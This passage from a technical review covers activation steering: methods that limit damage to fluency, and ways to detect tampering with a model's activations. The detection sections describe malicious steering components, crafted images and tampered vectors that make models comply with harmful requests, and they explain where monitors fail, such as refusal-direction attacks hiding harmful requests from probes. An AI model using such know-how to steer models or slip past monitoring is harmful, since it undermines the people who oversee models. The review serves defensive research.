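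Larger pushes explain the collapses under MERA more simply than distance from natural activations does. In Gemma 2 2B, MERA's average multiplier on the refusal task was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for In-Distribution Steering, and its perplexity was 18.1, compared with 7.85. On a task about preferring immediate rewards, In-Distribution Steering pushed slightly harder than MERA (0.33 against 0.28), and their perplexities were almost the same (3.98 and 3.92). Vogels and colleagues also attribute the collapses to larger pushes. They had calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-filtering task, so it may have been too high for refusals.

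Eshraghi and colleagues improved the fluency of a steered model by restoring each steered activation's original norm and clamping its projection on the steering vector to a set range. They argue that weaker steering doesn't explain the improvement, because the steering was identical with and without these safeguards. The settings were the same, but both safeguards can reduce the steering vector's share of an activation, so the steering may have been weaker with them.

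### Minimizing collateral change

Nguyen and colleagues hold the intended change fixed and minimize the rest. Let h be the original activation and x the new one, both scaled to length one, and let d be the target direction. Their method, COAST, fixes the cosine similarity between x and d and then minimizes:

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary activations, so the formula penalizes changes more along directions where natural activations are large. The search starts from a simple rotation of h toward d and adjusts the result while keeping the cosine and the norm fixed.

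This cost is almost the opposite of the distance in In-Distribution Steering. Suppose natural activations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. For a shift of 5 from the mean:

| Direction of the shift | Mahalanobis distance | COAST cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 10 | 0.5 | 2,500 |
| Standard deviation 1 | 5 | 25 |

The second shift is more dangerous if judged by Mahalanobis distance, because natural activations seldom go that far in its direction. COAST treats the first as more harmful because it changes information that the model uses heavily. In the experiments described earlier, pushes along high-variance directions did more damage, which supports COAST's view and is evidence against the idea that distance from natural activations causes most of the damage.

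In Qwen2.5 14B, the correlation between the COAST cost and accuracy was below −0.9 on all six benchmarks. The comparison mixed different steering strengths, so anything else that grows with strength would correlate with accuracy too. At equal steering success, COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than plain addition in the four models tested.

Minimizing the cost doesn't seem to account for most of that gain, because simple norm-preserving rotation performed nearly as well. Averaged over all strengths, the two methods differed by at most 2.1 percentage points in steering success and 0.4 points in accuracy. Rotation already reaches the chosen cosine with the smallest possible movement, and choosing the direction more carefully added little.

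### Projecting steered activations back

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, a different group from the one that developed SKOP, provide the best evidence that restoring natural activations helps. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a middle layer of Llama. Such a model learns to recover a natural activation from a noisy one. To repair a steered activation a, they first standardize it and mix it with an equal share of random noise ε:

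z = 0.5a + 0.5ε

The diffusion model then removes the noise in 20 small steps. A coordinate that steering has pushed to 6 standard deviations starts this process at about 3, plus or minus the noise, and the model moves it toward values that are plausible given the other coordinates. More noise would allow a stronger correction but preserve less of the steering and the original text.

The researchers tested this on personas, positive sentiment and 500 SAE features. They varied the strength with and without the repair and compared how strongly the concept appeared at each level of fluency. In all three tests, the concept appeared more strongly with the repair at the same fluency. Comparing at equal fluency is fairer than comparing at equal strength, because the repair undoes part of the push. In one sentiment example, a relative strength of 1.6 with the repair gave the same fluency score as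 1.2 without it.

At those strengths, the model under the ordinary method continued "as a young child," with "I was a very good student" three times in a row. With the repair, it wrote about being fascinated by the story of a little girl. The two methods had the same fluency score because the score was based on cross-entropy, which can miss repetition. The repair may therefore reduce repetition more than such scores indicate.

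Diffusion models trained with more computing power also improved steering more. This supports the distance account, since a better model of natural activations should bring steered ones closer to them. But the experiments lack a control that moves each steered activation just as far without making it more natural, so part of the benefit might come from weakening harmful components of the steering vector.

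The repair also has limits. It helped most when the steering vector was longer than the activation, but the text was often poor in those cases anyway. In examples of an evil persona, both methods scored only 34 out of 100 for fluency. The diffusion model processes each token without using the surrounding text, so it can produce an activation that is natural for a different sentence. Repairing unsteered activations still raised Llama 3.1 8B's cross-entropy by about 0.05.

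*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds a similar correction into the model itself. Later layers keep only the strongest features of an activation, so they can discard parts of a steering push that don't resemble any feature. On the same test, fluency fell more slowly as steering increased than it did in an ordinary transformer, and the highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18. The two models may differ in other ways that affect steering, so this is weaker evidence than results from repairing activations in a single model.

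### Equal distance, unequal damage

A small part of a steering vector can cause much of the harm. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) looks for "sharp" directions, in which small changes to the vector change the model's behavior most abruptly. Removing them typically shortened the steering vector by less than 3% and left its cosine similarity with the original above 0.974, so the removed part was at most about 23% as long as the original vector. Yet sharp directions accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in next-token probabilities, and steering along them alone moved behavior the wrong way in 53% to 100% of cases.

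Two changes to an activation can therefore have quite different effects even when their lengths and directions are nearly the same. More distance can even reduce the damage, as it did when Aparin and Gaintseva lengthened strongly steered activations.

Distance from natural activations probably causes some of the damage at high intervention strengths, since projecting activations back toward natural ones helps there even when outputs are compared at equal fluency. At moderate strengths, the size and direction of the change to the activations explain more of the results than distance does, and methods that limit distance have little advantage over other methods with the same effect.

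The weekday experiments are hard to generalize to free text. They change one token's activation in a late layer and measure one answer, so they can't show whether an altered activation would start a loop. Weekdays also have a known order, but nobody knows what curve, if any, connects refusal with compliance. Wurgaft and colleagues list sycophancy, refusal and whole passages as untested. Natural paths may also get harder to find as the number of possible outputs grows. The learned method did well with 7 weekdays and 12 months, but it did worse than a straight line with 22 letters and 91 ages. In free text, a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more.

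## Detecting tampering with activations

Broken text can be a sign that someone has changed a model's activations. This sign is useful only if tampering breaks the text more often than ordinary use does. Defenders who have access to the machine running the model can also check the activations directly.

### Who might change activations

Anyone who controls the serving software, such as a hosting company or an intruder on its servers, can change activations directly. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The plug-in adds steering vectors at chosen layers, and operators can set a different strength for each request. It can also record activations or their norms, so it could help with monitoring. Customers who use the model over the internet normally see only the text and perhaps some token probabilities.

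People who run a model themselves may load a steering component that someone else made. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-source steering libraries and platforms. They found no digital signatures or hash checks, which would show whether someone had altered a file. Components could read and change the residual stream at any layer, and nothing monitored the activations while the model ran.

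Users of a steering component can inspect it and compare activations with and without it. But they expect it to change activations, so a change alone isn't suspicious. Checking where a vector came from isn't enough either. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) considers a certificate proving that a vector was computed correctly from a set of example texts, but the certificate doesn't show that the texts are harmless.

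Attackers can also move the activations in a chosen direction without changing the software, by crafting an input such as an image. The software still works correctly, and the activations are reachable because an input produced them.

Activations can also change without an attacker. Servers often share one KV cache between requests that begin with the same text. According to *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026), a request may receive keys and values from a copy of the model with different weights or numerical precision. Memory errors can also corrupt the cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes a checksum that detects any single flipped bit and hardly slows the server. A checksum only detects changes made after the program saves the values, so it would miss activations that were already wrong.

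### Warning signs in the text

A text monitor can count repeated sequences, measure perplexity with a second model, or track the entropy of the next-token probabilities if the server provides them. Perplexity and entropy need both upper and lower limits, because incoherent text raises them and repetitive loops can lower them.

Such a monitor would catch crude steering but miss the coherent harmful answers that Qwen3.5-27B gave when steered at moderate strength in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

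Tampered steering components can also leave the text coherent. Yan and colleagues found no significant difference in perplexity between a malicious component and a clean baseline. In experiments by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, tampered vectors made models comply with 20% to 55% of harmful requests. The judges were instructed to count looping, incoherent or off-topic answers as safe, so the answers counted as compliant were readable.

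Ordinary use also causes false alarms. Unsteered models can fall into loops, as described earlier, and song lyrics and tables are naturally repetitive. A sudden self-correction might be another clue, but McKenzie and colleagues saw it mainly at intermediate steering strengths, and reasoning models often correct themselves without steering.

A better test is to compare a system's current behavior with its past behavior on the same prompts and sampling settings. If the share of looping answers jumps from 1% to 10% after someone installs a component, the component is a likely cause. Normal-looking text, however, is little evidence that nobody has tampered with the activations.

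### Norms, distances and probes

An activation's norm is a weak sign of tampering. Adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation increases the norm by only 12%, and norms often differ more than that between tokens. The length of a supplied steering vector doesn't help much either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that tampering with the vector left its length essentially unchanged in seven of eight combinations of model and steering target.

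Distance from natural activations has detected anomalies well in some tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) examines models that behave differently depending on whether the prompt involves Alice or Bob. On an addition task, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.925 across the layers of a Meta model and 0.891 across those of a Mistral model. In the best layer of each, it separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. But these results cover a single task, and the models had learned the unusual behavior in training. On Liu and Chen's planted pathways, distances measured at the edited activation often did worse than guessing.

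A simple calculation shows why it helps to know which direction to monitor. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, treat natural activations as normally distributed around an average for the prompt, with covariance Σ. The strength of the signal from a steering vector v is then:

α · √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This is the size of the push in units of natural variation. Suppose the defender knows the vector's direction and the prompt's average, and sets the alarm so that 5% of clean activations trigger it:

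| Size of the push, in standard deviations | Detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 4 | 99% |

A defender who doesn't know which direction the activations were pushed in has to use the total distance. With 4,096 coordinates, the squared Mahalanobis distance of clean activations averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. A push of four standard deviations along one direction raises that average by only 16, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

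Monitoring many known directions raises the combined false-alarm rate. With 20 independent probes that each have a 5% false-alarm rate, 64% of clean prompts would trigger at least one. To keep the combined rate at 5%, each probe's rate must be about 0.26%. Each probe then detects 89% of pushes of four standard deviations, down from 99%, and 58% of pushes of three, down from 91%.

Probes have also detected attacks made through images. In *SteeringFrames*, Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari (2026) tested them on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text. Each probe measured the projection of the last prompt token's activation onto one direction and raised an alarm if the projection left its usual range, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Probes on the direction the attack targeted raised alarms on 91% to 100% of 96 prompts.

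Probes on random directions fired much less often, with medians between 6% and 49% depending on the attack. Probes on other personality traits often fired too, because their directions overlapped with the target. Random noise of the same size as an attack triggered the probes on at most 7% of prompts, so they were responding to steering rather than to image changes in general.

However, a probe that detects tampering well can still fail to screen out harmful requests. The refusal direction normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. An attack on that direction made harmful requests look harmless, and the AUROC fell to 0.55. Whether a probe detects such tampering probably depends on what the defender treats as normal. If the normal range includes harmless requests, a harmful request that looks harmless may go undetected.

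A defender can check the direction of a supplied vector before using it. Aidakhmetov and colleagues removed each tampered vector's component along the refusal direction, which eliminated about 82% of the extra compliance with harmful requests and left the vectors' advertised effects intact. The check needs to run only once per vector, but it doesn't protect against changes along directions it doesn't cover.

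### The response of later layers

Norm growth separated natural activations from random ones in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments, with an AUROC of 0.983 in Llama's best layer. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a detector with that AUROC would identify 91% of random activations at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but only 46% at 0.1%.

Steered activations would probably be harder to detect than these random ones, because they still contain the natural activation. The monitor would also have to be close to the edited layer, since norm growth moves back toward normal over the following layers. Norm growth might still work as an alarm, but Finlayson and colleagues' results don't show that it works on steered activations.

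Some features inside a model respond to steering vectors. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. Hundreds of thousands of features, which the paper calls evidence carriers, become more active as the vector gets stronger. They are most common just after the edited layer, and each responds to particular directions.

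The evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of later features, called gates, that normally promote the answer "No". Adding or subtracting a steering vector makes the most important gate less active. With the top gates restored to their unsteered levels, the model reported 10.1% of injections, down from 39.5%.

A monitor could read the gates directly instead of asking the model. But the gates were measured while the model was answering a question about injected thoughts, so they might respond differently during ordinary use. The gates also miss some vectors. The model reported an injection in 97% of trials for the "trees" vector but in none for "monuments".

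Other methods compare a model's whole computation with a reference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then flags prompts on which the two differ. This method detected several behaviors hidden in a model's weights, including backdoors and censorship of particular topics. It may not detect a steering component that is always on, because the second model would learn to copy its effect.

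*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the activations of the first few output tokens to predict whether steering will succeed. Its dataset has 1.4 million steered responses covering 150 concepts. Early activations may help a defender judge whether an intervention will succeed before the model finishes responding, but this is a different task from detecting whether a response was steered.

A defense can also work without first identifying the tampering. Yan and colleagues suppressed anomalous changes to activations while the model ran, which cut the success rate of their own attack by 80% in the setting they tested.

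### Asking the model

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. In some trials, he added a vector for one of 50 words to the activations. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A response counted only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from seeing the word in its own output.

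The publicly released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Claude Opus 4.1 didn't answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions under the same steering, so a general bias toward "yes" probably doesn't explain its detections. It detected random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much longer than the word vectors that worked best.

Detection also depended on telling Claude what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, steering raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognized the injected concept. Claude often failed to detect weak injections, and strong ones produced garbled text, so self-report, like steering itself, can work only within a limited range of strengths.

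A model's activations can show tampering more clearly than its answers do. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during an earlier part of a conversation, so any trace of the steering had to come through the KV cache. The model usually denied that anything had happened, but its middle layers contained a clear sign of the steering, which faded in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

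Training strongly affects these reports. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Detection rates therefore mean little without the false-alarm rate. In earlier work described in the paper, steering a Mistral model made it more inclined to say "yes" even to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?". The same researcher later tested detection without yes-or-no questions and still found it better than chance.

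### Training models to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected vectors. They used vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths. The training data also included clean activations and random vectors, for which the correct answer was that there was no injection. The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The table shows five of the models:

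| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the models raised a false alarm in the main test's 125 clean trials. In a separate test of where in the prompt the injection occurred, Gemma's false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%. When the researchers trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through the network, it reported an injection every time, even when there was none.

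Detection rose sharply with injection strength, as the formula for signal strength predicts. Gemma detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

The models detected new kinds of vectors more often when their directions were close to those of vectors from the training method. The researchers built vectors in other ways and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of those with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more to the vectors from the training method, 64% at 0.7, and at most 9% below 0.3. It detected no vectors in random directions, partly because the training had taught it to ignore them. The models had therefore learned to recognize a family of steering vectors, not unusual activations in general.

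Later layers gradually turned the injected vectors toward a shared direction. In Gemma, their average cosine similarity with this direction rose from about 0.2 at the edited layer to 0.75 at the last one. Adding a vector that imitated the result at the last layer made the model just as likely to report an injection as steering it in the usual place, while adding the original steering vector at the last layer did not make it as likely to.

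Noticing the steering didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models toward wrong answers on factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, a visible warning sign. The trained version stayed fluent and often gave the wrong answer.

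Training also made the models less safe and less accurate. Even without steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1%. Gemma's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU and from 82.8% to 13.0% on GSM8K. Reducing the size of the weight changes by 10% raised these scores to 58.0% and 33.2% while keeping detection high. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance to steering may require training models to answer correctly while steered, not only to report the steering.

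### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is tampered with, and the detector flags 95% of tampered runs and 5% of clean ones. In a million runs, it flags 95 of the 100 tampered ones and 49,995 clean ones, so about 1 alarm in 500 is real.

The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate if detection stays at 95%:

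| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 |

A stricter threshold would lower the false-alarm rate but miss more tampering. Published tests are usually too small to establish very low false-alarm rates. Lindsey's experiment had no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 clean trials without an alarm.

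The problem is much smaller if the tampering affects every run. In 100 runs, the same detector would raise about 5 alarms on a clean system and 95 on a tampered one, so counting alarms would quickly show whether the system had been tampered with. Tampering that affects only some runs is harder to find. If it affects 1% of them, the detector would raise an average of about 59 alarms in 1,000 runs instead of 50, and chance alone would often produce a difference that large. In 10,000 runs, the expected numbers are 590 and 500, a clear difference if false alarms are independent.

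### Recomputing on a trusted copy

A defender who suspects the serving software can run the same model on a trusted machine and compare the results. Small differences are normal, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, even though the program always picked the most likely token.

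Token-DiFR has the provider and the verifier use the same random seed for sampling. The verifier feeds the finished text through the trusted copy of the model and works out which token that copy would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of tokens match in honest runs. If two tokens differ, the score is the gap between their logits after adding the sampling noise. Rounding differences could explain a gap of 0.01 but would be unlikely to explain a gap of 8.

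The researchers tested detection on models whose weights the provider had secretly compressed to 4 bits. Using only the output text, they reached an AUROC above 0.999 with 300 tokens, counting only false-alarm rates of up to 1%. Comparing compressed activations achieved the same with 2 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the KV cache less precisely, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 output tokens to detect from the text alone.

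Karvonen and colleagues did not test steering, but the method should often detect steering that changes an answer, because such steering has to change at least one token. Activation fingerprints show only that a text and a set of activations are consistent, not that the model chose the text.

Other methods reduce recomputation. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compact fingerprint of the largest activation values, which a third party can check by rerunning the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) has the client recompute selected parts of the model in protected hardware and accept differences within a set tolerance.

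*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi et al., 2026) describes a way for clients to check whether a provider has altered activations or weights, used a cheaper model or changed the output. The provider must first publish a short code that ties it to one set of activations. The client then picks some layers and checks parts of their calculations without rerunning the whole model. On Llama 2 13B, this method detected 96.0% of attacks, compared with 82.6% for TOPLOC, which can miss changes in early layers that hardly affect the last layer. The method added about 1% to the provider's computing time. The tested attacks included random noise but not steering vectors, and the method can find errors only in the parts the client checks.

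None of these comparisons exposes a crafted image, because the trusted copy would process the same image and produce the same activations. They also fail to detect a malicious steering component if the trusted copy loads it too. To detect one, the defender has to run the model with and without the component and test behavior that it shouldn't affect. In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' experiments, clean vectors led to compliance with under 11% of harmful requests in seven of eight cases, so checking whether the model still refused such requests could have revealed many of the tampered vectors.

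When the tampering may come from the server itself, monitors and recomputation work well together. A trusted copy of the model can process finished text about three to five times as fast as a model generates it, so checking every run would add very roughly 20% to 33% to the total computation. If the defender instead checks only the runs flagged by the detector with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, it would recheck about 50,000 runs in a million, including 95 of the 100 tampered ones. Choosing the same number of runs at random would include only about 5.
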